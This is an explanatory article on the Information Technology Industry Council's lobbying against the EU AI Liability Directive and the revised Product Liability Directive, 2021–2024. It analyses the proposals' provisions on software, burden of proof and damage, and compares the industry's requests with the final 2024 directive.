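# The Information Technology Industry Council's opposition to the EU AI Liability Directive

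## ITI and the two liability proposals of 2022

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) is a trade association that represents large technology companies before governments. From 2021 it argued against, or tried to narrow, a European Union plan to help people claim compensation when software or artificial intelligence harms them. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published the plan on 28 September 2022 as two proposals. The AI Liability Directive (AILD) would have eased the burden of proof for people who had to show that somebody was at fault for damage from AI. The product liability proposal would replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive, which makes producers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. The Commission withdrew the AILD in 2025. The product liability proposal became law in 2024, after changes, and applies from 9 December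 2026.

ITI dates from 1916 and has its head office in Washington. In a submission on a Canadian bill, ITI (2023) described its members as internet and e-commerce companies, network equipment suppliers, hardware and software companies, and consumer electronics firms. It had 80 members in December 2022, and Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Amazon and Intel as members. ITI joined the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that lobby the EU institutions, in January 2015 (entry 061601915428-87) and opened a Brussels office in October 2017.

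LobbyFacts' *ITI* page, which reproduces the register entry as of February 2024, puts ITI's EU lobbying costs at €600,000 to €699,999 for the year from December 2022 to November 2023. ITI declared twelve lobbyists, equal to six full-time posts. The sum covers all of ITI's EU lobbying, from data flows to taxation, with no separate figure for liability. The page also lists ITI's meetings with commissioners, their staff and directors-general, but not those with lower-ranking officials. One listed meeting, on product liability, was a video call with a member of the cabinet of Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market. It took place on 16 September 2022, twelve days before the proposals came out, and included other lobbyists.

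### Fault, strict liability and the place of software

Under fault-based liability, the ordinary rule in national law, an injured person must prove that the defendant breached a duty and that the breach caused the damage. Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was careless. If a glass bottle explodes in a customer's hand, the 1985 Product Liability Directive requires the customer to prove the injury, a defect in the bottle and a causal link between the two, however well the factory inspected its bottles. A product is defective when it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect.

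The drafters of the 1985 law had physical goods in mind. A machine containing software counted as a product, but standalone software and online services that a device depends on did not fit the law's definitions well. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Artificial intelligence liability directive* (2023) reports that the Commission's 2018 evaluation found it unclear how far the law covered software, data and digital content. A producer could also escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went into circulation, which makes sense for a bottle but much less for a device whose maker updates its software every month. A companion briefing from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023) noted that the old rules did not settle who was liable for defects arising from such updates.

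### The consultation and the letter of August 2022

The Commission ran a public consultation on both subjects from 18 October 2021 to 10 January 2022. It used one questionnaire for both, and the blog Techrights (2022) kept a copy. The Commission counted 291 responses on product liability but only 233 on AI liability, probably because some respondents skipped the questions on AI.

ITI saw no need to reopen the 1985 law. In its later comments on the product liability proposal, ITI (2022) cited its consultation answer and recalled that "our industry" had opposed a review because the law had proved effective and there was a "lack of concrete evidence to date on specific shortcomings of its applicability". Other associations agreed. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2021) warned against revising a framework that already worked well. The software association BSA asked the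 Commission not to "fix a problem that does not exist", and AmCham EU's *Civil liability* (2022) opposed any new legislation on liability for AI.

ITI was right about the 1985 law's general record, since the 2018 evaluation called the law effective on the whole. The evaluation also listed shortcomings, which the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* (2022) repeats: unclear definitions for digital products, a burden of proof that was hard to meet in complex cases, and a rule that barred claims for property damage below €500. In the consultation, 77% of respondents thought that technically complex products made it difficult for injured people to prove their case. The share was 95% among consumer organisations, NGOs and members of the public, and 38% among businesses.

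Hard numbers were scarce. The Commission estimated that easing the burden of proof and loosening the limits on claims would raise compensation by between €0.20 million and €43.54 million a year across the EU. The upper figure is more than two hundred times the lower, which suggests that nobody knew how many people were going uncompensated. ITI had a point there. But people who cannot prove a claim mostly do not bring one, so there would be few failed AI cases in court whether or not the law worked.

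ITI put its name to a joint letter before the proposals appeared. It is one of nine signatories of the *Joint Industry Letter on the PLD and AI Directive* (2022), dated 24 August and addressed to Breton and to Didier Reynders, the commissioner for justice. CCIA's *9 Associations Call for Balanced Liability Rules for Consumers and Businesses* (2022) publicised it a week later. The associations made four requests:

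- keep standalone software and other intangible products out of the definition of a product;
- leave out non-material damage, such as privacy infringements and psychological harm;
- do not reverse the burden of proof for all AI and software;
- do not impose strict liability on online marketplaces.

The signatories wrote that they knew of no evidence that the existing rule on the burden of proof put consumers at a disadvantage. They accepted that easing or reversing the burden might suit "very specific cases", depending on the harm and on how opaque the product was. The letter came late in the drafting, after the Commission's internal review board had examined the impact assessment for the AILD on 6 April.

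### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) rests on the argument that AI's opacity, autonomy and complexity can make the link between a careless act and a system's output too hard or too expensive for a victim to prove. In an ordinary negligence claim, the careless act leads directly to the damage, but with AI it influences a system whose output causes the damage. If victims cannot prove that link, courts might adapt existing rules case by case, and businesses could not predict the result.

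The AILD offered a narrow remedy that would have left national definitions of fault and damage unchanged and created no new duties. Its two operative provisions were both tied to the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, which was still a draft in 2022.

Article 3 dealt with evidence. The AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, those with serious consequences for safety or fundamental rights, to keep technical documentation and logs, but gives an injured person no right to see them. Article 3 would have let a court order a provider or a professional user to hand over relevant evidence about a specific high-risk system. Someone who had not yet sued could also have applied, but only after asking the company and being refused. All applicants would have needed enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court would have had to limit the order to what was necessary and proportionate, and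 to protect trade secrets. If a defendant disobeyed the order in a lawsuit, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached the duty which the missing evidence concerned, unless the defendant showed otherwise.

Article 4 dealt with causation. A court would have presumed the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output if three conditions held:

1. The claimant had proved the fault, or the court had presumed it under Article 3. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
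2. It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the system's failure to produce one, gave rise to the damage.

So the presumption covered only the link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output. Failing to file paperwork with a regulator would not have triggered it in an injury case, since missing paperwork does not affect how a machine behaves. Running a system outside its approved area could have triggered it.

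For providers of high-risk systems, the presumption was further limited to breaches of the AI Act's requirements on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and prompt corrective action. It did not apply if the provider showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link without it. For other systems, it applied only where the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. Private users were mostly exempt, and every defendant could rebut the presumption.

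The AILD was also not meant to apply where an AI system only gives information or advice and a person weighs it before acting. The European Commission reasoned that the damage can then be traced to a human act and is no harder to prove than usual. This exclusion appeared in recital 15, part of the explanatory preamble, rather than in an article. Courts use recitals to interpret a directive, but recitals are not binding, so the boundary would have been open to dispute.

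The Commission also presented the AILD as good for business. Its economic study estimated that harmonised rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, mainly because companies would not face 27 diverging sets of national AI rules. That benefit was not assured, because the study measured it against national laws that governments were still considering, and because the AILD set only minimum rules, so each country could keep or adopt rules more favourable to claimants. The Commission put off the question of strict liability for AI operators, which the European Parliament had asked for in 2020, to a review five years after the deadline for countries to write the directive into national law.

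### What the product liability proposal would have changed

The product liability proposal went further, because it widened strict liability. Its definition of a product included software, and the preamble expressly named AI systems, whether they run on a device or in the cloud. The software's developer would count as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity would be exempt. A digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system, would count as a component.

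The list of damage, which already covered death, physical injury and property damage, also grew to include medically recognised harm to psychological health and the loss or corruption of data, unless the data was used only for work. The €500 threshold was removed. The European Commission left out claims for discrimination and breaches of privacy because it thought other laws dealt with them better. It had considered an option that covered them, with discrimination by AI recruitment software as an example, but preferred a narrower one.

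A claimant still had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The nine associations had asked the Commission not to fully reverse the burden of proof, and it declined to do so because it said a full reversal could hamper innovation. Instead, it proposed to help claimants in two ways. First, a court could order the defendant to disclose evidence once the claim was plausible, whether or not the product was high-risk. Second, the court would presume a defect if the defendant disobeyed such an order, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The court would also presume the causal link if the damage was of a kind typical of the defect.

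A broader presumption applied where technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult. The claimant then had to show that the product had contributed to the damage, and that it was likely defective or that a defect was a likely cause. The preamble gave the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The defendant could contest both the difficulty of proof and the likelihood.

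### A robot mower and a hiring system

Suppose a manufacturer sends a software update to its robot mowers overnight. The next morning one of them fails to stop and cuts a neighbour's foot, and the neighbour sues the manufacturer.

| The neighbour must prove | National fault law | With the AILD | Product liability proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | The injury | The injury | The injury |
| What went wrong | A breach of duty, such as careless testing of the update | The same breach | A defect; an obvious malfunction in normal use is enough to presume one |
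| First causal link | That the breach made the mower fail to stop | That the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the failure | No separate step |
| Second causal link | That the failure to stop caused the injury | The same | That the defect caused the injury; the court presumes it if the injury is typical of the defect |

The table gives the general pattern, but some national laws already treat claimants more generously. The AILD column assumes that the directive's other conditions are met. If the mower's AI was not high-risk, the neighbour would have had no right to documents under Article 3, and the court would have had to find that the first link was excessively difficult to prove.

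Product liability is the better route here. The neighbour need not know who tested the update or how. The manufacturer could not argue that the mower was safe when it left the shop, because Article 10(2) of the proposal removed that defence where the defect came from an update within the manufacturer's control. The AILD would have mattered more if the careless party were someone else, such as a gardening firm that ran the mower against its instructions. A firm that only uses a product is not its manufacturer, so a claim against it has to rest on fault.

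The outcome is different in the hiring case. An employer uses a system that scores job applications and automatically rejects those below a threshold. It rejects a well-qualified applicant because the provider trained it on poor data, and the applicant loses the chance of a salary.

| The applicant must prove | National fault law | With the AILD | Product liability proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | A loss that national law compensates | The same | Death, injury, property damage or data loss; a lost job is none of these, so the claim fails |
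| What went wrong | A breach of duty by the provider or the employer | For the provider, a breach of a listed AI Act requirement, such as data quality; for the employer, for instance, use against the instructions | – |
| First causal link | That the breach produced the low score | That the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the score | – |
| Second causal link | That the score led to the rejection and the loss | The same | – |

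However bad the software, strict liability would help this applicant only if they had a medically recognised psychological injury. Even then, they would have to show that the system was unsafe, a test that fits recruitment software poorly. Of the two proposals, only the AILD covered the ordinary case, in which there is no such injury. Recruitment software was on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the applicant could have asked a court for the relevant records on the training data before deciding whether to sue. Without those records, an applicant who has received a two-line rejection has little chance of finding out that the data were at fault.

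The AILD would have given the applicant only limited help. EU equality law already shifts part of the burden of proof to an employer once an applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, for example by sex or ethnic origin, so the AILD would have added most in claims against the software's provider. Some national laws rarely compensate purely financial loss caused by carelessness, and the AILD would not have changed that. If a recruiter had looked at the score before rejecting the applicant, recital 15 would probably have put the claim outside the directive. The Commission's reason for that exclusion is weakest when the recruiter follows the score without knowing how the system arrived at it, because the applicant is still left with an unexplained score.

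## ITI's case against strict liability for software and AI, December 2022

In December 2022 ITI sent the Commission ten pages of comments on the product liability proposal. ITI called strict liability a powerful tool for "a very limited number of cases" and argued that software and AI should not be among them. It spent most of the submission going through the proposal's articles and asking lawmakers to delete, narrow or clarify them. It gave no figures on claims, costs or insurance premiums.

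### Software as a product

Article 4(1) of the proposal added software to the definition of a product. ITI objected that software differs from hardware because a company can repair it remotely, it "cannot physically act upon any person or property", and it always contains bugs, whereas hardware faults are less frequent.

ITI's point about physical harm fails for software that controls a machine, such as the code that stops a robot mower. ITI could answer that the 1985 law already covered the mower as a whole, and that it was mainly objecting to liability for standalone software, which is true. But standalone software can injure people too. If a phone app miscalculates an insulin dose, the patient who follows it may end up in hospital. Koch, Borghetti and colleagues, academic lawyers writing for a non-profit that works on European law reform, made this point in *Response of the European Law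 Institute to the Public Consultation* before the proposal existed. They thought it inconsistent to treat software as a product inside a device but not when a user downloads it separately. They also wanted to cover software that runs on the provider's servers, since users expect much the same safety from it.

The ability to repair a product remotely is, if anything, a reason for more liability. A company that can fix its product after the sale has more control over safety than a bottle maker has, and the fix comes too late for a person who is already hurt. In *The European AI Liability Directives*, Hacker (2023) applies a standard argument from the economics of law that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which is usually the manufacturer or developer.

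ITI was right that testing cannot find every bug, but a bug is a defect only if it makes the product less safe than people are entitled to expect, for example by preventing a mower from stopping. A misplaced menu button would not count as a defect. Hardware makers get no exemption for unavoidable faults either. A few glass bottles will explode however careful the factory is, and strict liability exists partly for such cases. A person hurt by an unavoidable bug could never win a claim that required proof of carelessness.

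ITI added that consumers could already rely on fault-based claims, contract claims and the EU's 2019 directives on digital content and the sale of goods. But contract rules mainly help the buyer and offer little to an injured neighbour who bought nothing. Even for buyers, as Koch and colleagues point out, the Sale of Goods Directive leaves claims for damages to national law.

ITI had a better case on "related services", the proposal's term for digital services that counted as components. It complained that the definition in Article 4(4) could cover many services delivered through apps, while the same services provided offline would stay outside strict liability. Koch and colleagues also wanted to exclude the regular supply of data such as maps for navigation devices, which the Commission had included. Their main reason was that a contract usually governs this supply, and the people the contract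 protects can seek compensation under it.

ITI's underlying warning was that the EU might become the first jurisdiction to apply strict liability to services and software, and that this would slow the spread of AI in Europe. Koch and colleagues accept that overly generous protection could discourage innovation, but add that too little could damage consumers' trust. The Pan-European Organisation of Personal Injury Lawyers (PEOPIL) replied in *Personal Injury Litigation in the Digital Age* (2024) that there is no evidence that Europe's competitiveness depends on how much liability industry bears. PEOPIL's members have a professional interest in generous rules, ITI's members have a commercial interest in narrow ones, and neither organisation measured the effect.

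### What counts as a defect in AI

ITI's most technical argument concerned Article 6, which defines a defect. Product liability lawyers, particularly in the United States, distinguish three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle. A design defect affects every copy. A warning defect is a missing or wrong instruction. ITI argued that software has no manufacturing defects, because code is copied perfectly. It said design claims usually depend on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm and chosen a reasonable alternative, and that foreseeing harm is "nearly impossible" for general-purpose AI. It also argued that claims about warnings become negligence inquiries anyway.

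Article 6 does not use these categories. It keeps the test of expected safety and requires courts to consider all the circumstances, including "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". Courts must therefore look at how people would use the product, but the developer need not have foreseen the particular accident. The categories still matter in European practice. Hacker also applies them to EU law, and cites a 2009 judgment on airbags in which Germany's Federal Court of Justice treated a comparison with safer designs as part of the EU test.

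Hacker finds the categories easier to apply to AI than ITI did. An interrupted download that leaves part of a model missing would be a manufacturing defect, and instructions for AI can be wrong like those for any other product. Design claims are harder, and he expects most AI claims to be about design. His example is a fatal crash in May 2016, when a Tesla's Autopilot mistook a truck for a distant bridge, which no driver in a normal state would do. A system with this flaw could still reduce accidents by 90% overall. A court that asked whether a human would have made the same mistake would find such a system defective, but a court that looked at its whole record might not.

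Hacker prefers to judge the whole system by technical standards where they exist. Where there are none, he would presume a defect if the system performs worse than humans. A system that outperforms humans could still be defective if a reasonable, safer design was available to the developer. ITI was right that the concept of a defect is hard to apply to AI, but courts can work out a test without exempting the technology. PEOPIL also accepts that the concept is hard to apply, and concludes that developers should carry more of the burden of proof.

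ITI's remark about warnings also weakens its wider case. If liability for warnings amounts to negligence in practice, it is less severe than ITI suggested elsewhere. Hacker says design defects are similar, because the claimant has to show that the developer fell short of a standard of conduct, which is close to proving fault.

ITI did not discuss the proposal's main protection against unforeseeable harm, the development-risk defence in Article 10(1)(e). Under this defence, a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the manufacturer's control. The 1985 law allowed countries to abolish the defence, and the proposal helped producers by removing that option. PEOPIL objected that a company that releases a system able to develop in harmful ways has accepted the risk.

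The defence may do little to protect developers of general-purpose AI. A developer can know that its model sometimes gives false answers without being able to predict which answer will hurt somebody. ITI's concern is most serious for these models, and Hacker partly shares it. One general model may serve a thousand applications, only one of them high-risk, and he thinks that applying high-risk liability rules to all of them could be prohibitively expensive. He would apply the strictest rules only to the high-risk use, and make the model's developer and the company that deploys it jointly liable.

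ITI also asked how courts should treat a product that keeps learning outside the developer's control, a factor listed in Article 6(1)(c). According to Hacker, many systems stop learning before release, and others continue only if someone programmed them to. He thinks developers who choose this should supervise what the system learns. Systems can pick up harmful behavior from their users, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016 when it learned racist language.

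### Supply chains, open-source code and marketplaces

An AI product may combine the work of many companies, some of which do not know of each other. ITI feared that a contributor could become liable because someone else altered or misused its work. It said it supported the "status quo", in which the law focuses on the final manufacturer. That misdescribes the 1985 law, since Article 3(1) already counted component makers as producers. It was unclear whether this included developers of pre-installed software, and Koch and colleagues wanted the new law to include them.

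The proposal exposed contributors to less liability than ITI suggested. Under Article 7(1), a component maker was liable only if its component was defective and made the finished product defective. Article 10(1)(f) gave it a defence if the defect came from the product's design or the final manufacturer's instructions. Anyone who substantially modified a product outside the original manufacturer's control also counted as a manufacturer.

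The defence still did not cover cases where a customer uses software for a purpose the developer has forbidden, such as a device maker putting speech-recognition software in a medical device. ITI asked for the defence to cover such cases. The request is fair, but a ban buried in the licence terms should not protect a developer who knows that customers ignore it.

Where both companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then split the cost. Koch and colleagues give the example of a smart watch that causes harm through a flaw in another company's software. The victim should be able to sue the watchmaker, which usually has a contract with the developer and can recover the money. This is sensible for victims, who cannot be expected to know whose code failed, but it is harder on a small company that pays first. PEOPIL notes that national rules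 on recovering a share differ widely, and that the proposal did not clearly extend its help with evidence to companies seeking reimbursement.

ITI supported excluding non-commercial open-source software (code that anyone may use and modify). The exclusion appeared only in recital 13, and ITI wanted it in the articles, as did Hacker and PEOPIL. But ITI also asked lawmakers to exempt all open-source software, including commercial products. Hacker wants companies to be liable for open-source code they build into their own products, because this gives them a reason to check it. Flaws in such code have led to some very damaging hacking campaigns. A blanket exemption might also let a company avoid liability for a paid product by publishing its code.

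ITI also welcomed the limits on online marketplaces' liability. Under Article 7(5) and (6), a marketplace could be liable only if the injured person could not identify a responsible company in the EU and the marketplace failed to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. ITI wanted the same treatment for fulfilment service providers, which store, pack and ship goods for other sellers. Article 7(3) made them liable when a manufacturer outside the EU had no importer or authorised representative in the EU. Amazon, an ITI member, runs both kinds of business. In return, ITI proposed accrediting authorised representatives and listing them in a public register, to prevent sellers from naming representatives who do not exist.

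PEOPIL sees no reason to make marketplaces the last parties to be held liable, since they are better placed than a warehouse operator to identify the importer. It also doubts that suppliers should be able to avoid liability just by naming the manufacturer. In 2010 French authorities discovered that the company PIP had been filling breast implants with non-medical silicone. PIP could not pay its victims, and its suppliers avoided liability under the 1985 law by naming PIP.

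### Psychological harm, lost data and the money limits

ITI argued that strict liability should apply to "direct, tangible and severe harm". It wanted lawmakers to remove psychological harm and the loss or corruption of data from the definition of damage in Article 4(6), which it cited as Article 2(6). It said that developers cannot foresee such losses and that the sums could be unlimited. It welcomed the Commission's decision to leave out privacy breaches and discrimination, and asked for the text to exclude them explicitly.

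The proposal covered only material losses, such as lost income after a psychological injury or the cost of restoring deleted files, so "unlimited" was an exaggeration. National law still governed compensation for distress. The psychological harm also had to be medically recognised, a condition that PEOPIL considers too narrow. It gives the example of passengers on an aircraft that plunges from 20,000 to 2,000 feet because of a defective engine part and then lands safely. The passengers believe for ten minutes that they are about to die, but without a recognised illness they might have no claim. ITI and PEOPIL both found the condition unclear, but ITI's concern was that it might admit too many claims.

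PEOPIL expects most private data losses to be financially negligible, because the large losses fall on businesses and the proposal excluded data used only for work. ITI also feared that people would claim twice, once under product law and once under data protection law. The preamble allowed both claims, so national courts would have had to prevent double payment.

ITI wanted to keep the €500 threshold for property damage to deter frivolous claims. Without it, a faulty update that deletes files from a million computers could produce a great many small claims. Hacker sees this as a reason to drop the threshold, because losses spread over many people can add up to serious harm that the company would otherwise never pay for. A €400 claim is also not frivolous just because it is small. PEOPIL adds that countries had interpreted the old rule differently, some as a minimum for bringing a claim and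 others as a deduction from every award.

ITI also wanted to keep a cap on liability. The 1985 law let each country cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, provided the cap was at least €70 million. ITI asked for a uniform cap across the EU so that companies could insure the risk. Hacker supports caps for the same reason, but as part of a stricter system in which victims of some high-risk AI would not have to prove a defect. ITI wanted the cap without the stricter liability. In a large enough disaster, victims who had proved their case would have had to share a fixed sum.

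### Evidence and the burden of proof

ITI complained that Article 8 set a very low threshold for disclosure orders, that the orders could be wide in scope, and that national courts would protect trade secrets unevenly. The last point was reasonable, because the text relied on broad terms such as "legitimate interests" that courts in different countries could apply differently. But ITI's own wording would have changed little, because ITI asked courts to check that disclosure of a trade secret was "relevant and necessary", and the proposal already required disclosure to be necessary and proportionate.

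Hacker thinks that requiring a plausible claim set the threshold too high for most claimants. He points out that a similar requirement in discrimination law often defeats people before they start. He would require only evidence of damage and of an AI system's involvement. When the claimant is a competitor, he would keep the full plausibility test because of the danger to trade secrets.

ITI asked why disobeying a disclosure order should lead to a presumption of defect, when courts could punish it like any other refusal to comply. But a fine does not replace the missing evidence, and a company might prefer paying it to revealing a damaging document. The presumption, which the defendant can still rebut, removes the advantage of withholding the document.

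ITI also said that many AI providers do not log their models' inputs and outputs, and that extensive logging would be a burden and could conflict with data protection law. But Article 8 covered only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so having no logs to hand over should not have triggered the presumption. The missing logs were a bigger problem for the claimant. Hacker would extend the disclosure duty to records that a company should legally have kept, which would cover providers that ignore the AI Act's record-keeping rules but not those with no legal duty to keep records.

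ITI worried most about the presumption in Article 9(4), which applied where technical or scientific complexity made proof excessively difficult. The preamble gave machine learning as an example of complex technology, and ITI warned that courts might apply the presumption to every AI system. It pointed out that some models, such as simple decision trees, are easy to interpret. Hacker agrees that machine learning is not always complex and reads the preamble as requiring a case-by-case assessment.

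ITI did not mention that, under the same provision, the claimant still had to show that the product contributed to the damage and that a defect or causal link was likely. ITI wanted to reserve the presumption for cases where proof was "objectively impossible". In an example from Hacker, a bank's face-recognition system wrongly identifies a customer, Ms Smith, as a robber, and the bank freezes her accounts. Only a quarter of the training images showed women. To prove causation, she would have to show that a system trained on balanced data would have recognised her correctly, although even good systems make mistakes. An expert with full access might retrain the model and compare the results, so her case would not meet ITI's test, even though the proof is far beyond her means. Ms Smith's losses are purely financial and would fall outside the product liability law, but a pedestrian whom a car's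 camera failed to recognise would face the same problem of proof.

ITI predicted "tremendous litigation" if the presumption had no clear limits. That prediction fits poorly with the Commission's upper estimate of €43.54 million a year in extra compensation. PEOPIL says the cost of going to court already deters speculative claims. PEOPIL also considers Article 9(4) too weak, because the defendant could contest whether proof was really so difficult, which would create a "trial within a trial".

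### Security flaws, updates and the ten-year limit

Article 6(1)(f) required courts to consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements when deciding whether a product is defective. ITI argued that a vulnerability should not count as a defect, because new ones keep appearing and users share responsibility for installing fixes. The text did not make every vulnerability a defect, but ITI's alternative would have excluded too much. A car is not as safe as people are entitled to expect if a stranger can disable its brakes over the internet.

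The proposal already met part of ITI's concern about updates. Under Article 10(2), a manufacturer lost the defence that a defect arose after the sale if the cause was a missing safety update, but only where this was within its control. ITI supported that limit and asked for two more: no liability for versions that the developer no longer supports, and none where a user fails to install an update. The first would let a company end its liability by ending support, even for a machine that people still use every day. The second is more reasonable, since a manufacturer cannot force an update on an owner who refuses it. PEOPIL accepts that an owner's failure to update might reduce compensation, provided the update was free and easily accessible, but says it should never cancel liability. A bystander, however, has no say over whether the owner updates the mower.

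Article 14 ended most claims ten years after the product went on the market, or fifteen if an injury was slow to appear. ITI called ten years impracticable for software and wanted the limit to match the shorter warranty period for digital content. It also asked lawmakers to confirm that an update does not restart the period. Otherwise, a regularly updated product might never reach the limit. But under ITI's rule, the owner of an eleven-year-old mower would have no claim under the product law for an injury caused by an update installed the day before. PEOPIL would abolish the limit for deaths and injuries, partly because AI systems may become dangerous only after years of use.

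### Two liability laws at once

ITI also objected to running the AILD alongside the product liability proposal, arguing that the combination would complicate the rules for AI developers and make Europe less competitive. It pointed out that the AILD provided for a review, after five years, of whether AI needed strict liability. On this view, that proposal was settling in 2022 a question that the Commission had put off in the AILD.

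The product proposal made manufacturers liable for defective AI, as they already were for other defective products, while the review was to consider strict liability for those who operate AI systems, such as a company running a fleet of delivery robots. The product proposal and the AILD also covered different losses. A job applicant rejected by faulty software, for example, could normally have claimed only under the AILD.

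ITI and PEOPIL both found the two proposals badly coordinated. Hacker argues that the line between fault and strict liability is largely fictional, because proving a design defect is so similar to proving a breach of duty. He would replace both proposals with a single regulation that is stricter on high-risk AI. ITI wanted less liability for software and AI, but its submission did not ask the Commission to withdraw either proposal.

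## The product liability negotiations and the law that resulted, 2023 to 2026

During 2023 the European Parliament and the Council, in which national governments negotiate EU laws, each worked out a position on the product liability proposal. ITI and eight other associations wrote to both on 24 May. In their letter, *Negotiations on the Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023), they asked lawmakers not to rush and to leave out software, AI applications and services, because these "must be integrated into a tangible product to create material harm". However, an insulin-dosing app could injure a user by recommending the wrong dose, even if it isn't built into a device. The associations also asked lawmakers to consider minimum and maximum limits on damages, and warned of "fishing expeditions", in which claimants demand documents in the hope of finding something to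 sue over.

Parliament did not take up the request on software. On 9 October its committees for the internal market and consumers (IMCO) and for legal affairs (JURI) adopted a joint position that still covered standalone software. The vote was 33 to 2, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Negotiation of the European Parliament´s Committees*. CCIA Europe praised the committees for adding safeguards for businesses in *Revised Product Liability Rules Adopted by European Parliament Committees* (2023). DOT Europe (2023), which represents internet companies, also saw improvements but objected to including standalone software and to what it called a "de-facto reversal" of the burden of proof.

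### The joint statement of October 2023

Parliament and the Council then began negotiating a common text. On 26 October ITI signed a joint statement, *The Revision of the Directive on Liability for Defective Products* (2023), with seven other associations: AFNUM, AmCham EU, BSA, CCIA Europe, the Developers Alliance, DOT Europe and the European Semiconductor Industry Association. All but the last had signed the May letter. They now accepted that software "is set to be part of the definition" of a product, and concentrated on limiting the consequences. They made six requests:

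1. Cover software only in proportion to how essential it is to a product that contains it or connects to it. Do not treat information as a product, including media files, e-books and source code.
2. Make the new types of damage measurable. Delete data loss, or at least limit it to irreversible damage of more than €1,000. Require doctors to certify psychological harm, with serious effects on the victim.
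3. Set a higher threshold for disclosure of evidence, and let both sides request it once proceedings have started.
4. Do not ease the burden of proof solely because a product is complex. The claimant should have to show excessive complexity and a "strong possibility" of a defect.
5. Treat a cybersecurity flaw as a defect only if it breaches EU or national law.
6. End liability when the software's expected lifecycle ends, and make any liability depend on the user having installed updates.

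The €1,000 floor was twice the old €500 threshold for property damage. If PEOPIL is right that most private data losses are negligible, the floor would have excluded most of them. The fourth request targeted a rule the Commission had not proposed, since its text already required a likely defect or causal link. It is also unclear whether a "strong possibility" is a higher or lower standard than likelihood.

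The last request went furthest. Under it, a neighbour whose foot was cut by a robot mower could have lost a claim about the mower's brakes because the owner had skipped an update to its map display. The statement also switched from "expected" to "intended" lifecycle within one paragraph. This matters because a company can decide how long it intends to support a product.

### What the final directive contains

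The negotiators reached a deal on the revised Product Liability Directive (revised PLD) in December 2023. BusinessEurope, the European employers' confederation, had "strong reservations" and questioned the need to overhaul a law that worked, much as ITI had done since 2021. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) records that national governments' ambassadors confirmed the compromise on 24 January 2024. Parliament voted for it on 12 March. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, Parliament and the Council signed the directive on 23 October 2024 and it entered into force on 8 December.

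The table compares ITI's main requests with the final text, the *Directive on liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024). It separates the requests ITI made alone in December 2022 from those it made jointly in 2023. The directive's article numbers differ from those in the proposal.

| Request | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out standalone software (May 2023 letter), or cover software only in proportion to its role in another product (October 2023 statement) | Article 4(1) includes software without such a limit; recital 13 names AI systems and cloud software | Refused |
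| Exclude information and source code (October 2023 statement) | Recital 13 excludes both | Met |
| Put the open-source exclusion in the articles and extend it to commercial software (ITI, 2022) | Article 2(2) excludes open-source software, but only outside commercial activity | Partly met |
| Delete data loss (ITI, 2022), or limit it to irreversible damage above €1,000 (October 2023 statement) | Article 6(1)(c) covers it with no minimum, but excludes data used for work; under recital 20, free recovery of the data may mean there is no loss | Partly met |
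| Delete psychological harm (ITI, 2022), or require a doctor's certificate and serious effects (October 2023 statement) | Article 6(1)(a) covers medically recognised harm; recital 21 adds medical certification and an effect on general health | Partly met |
| Raise the threshold for disclosure and open it to both sides (October 2023 statement) | Article 9(1) still requires only a plausible claim; Article 9(2) lets defendants request evidence too | Partly met |
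| Tighten the protection of trade secrets (ITI, 2022) | Article 9(3) to (5) keeps the test of necessity and proportionality; recital 45 lists minimum safeguards, such as redacted documents | Partly met |
| Presume a defect or causal link in complex cases only if proof is "objectively impossible" (ITI, 2022) | Article 10(4) requires "excessive difficulties" | Refused |
| Do not rely on complexity alone; require a "strong possibility" of a defect (October 2023 statement) | Article 10(4) also requires that the defect or causal link be likely | Partly met |
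| Count a cybersecurity flaw as a defect only if it breaks the law (October 2023 statement) | Article 7(2)(f) makes legal requirements one factor; recital 32 gives a breach only as an example | Refused |
| No liability if the user does not install an update (ITI, 2022; October 2023 statement) | Recital 51 protects the manufacturer if the harm comes from a safety update that the owner did not install; Article 13(2) allows a reduction if the injured person was at fault | Partly met |
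| No liability for unsupported versions (ITI, 2022) or after the expected lifecycle (October 2023 statement) | Article 11(2) has no such exception | Refused |
| Keep the €500 threshold (ITI, 2022) | Article 6 sets no minimum | Refused |
| Keep a cap on total liability (ITI, 2022) | Article 15 forbids limits in national law; recital 56 names financial ceilings | Refused |
| Shorten the ten-year limit for software (ITI, 2022) | Article 17 keeps ten years, and allows 25 for injuries that are slow to appear | Refused |
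| Confirm that updates do not restart the ten years (ITI, 2022) | Recital 58 confirms this, except for updates that substantially modify the product | Partly met |

Several of the concessions appear only in recitals, so they have less force than an exception in the articles.

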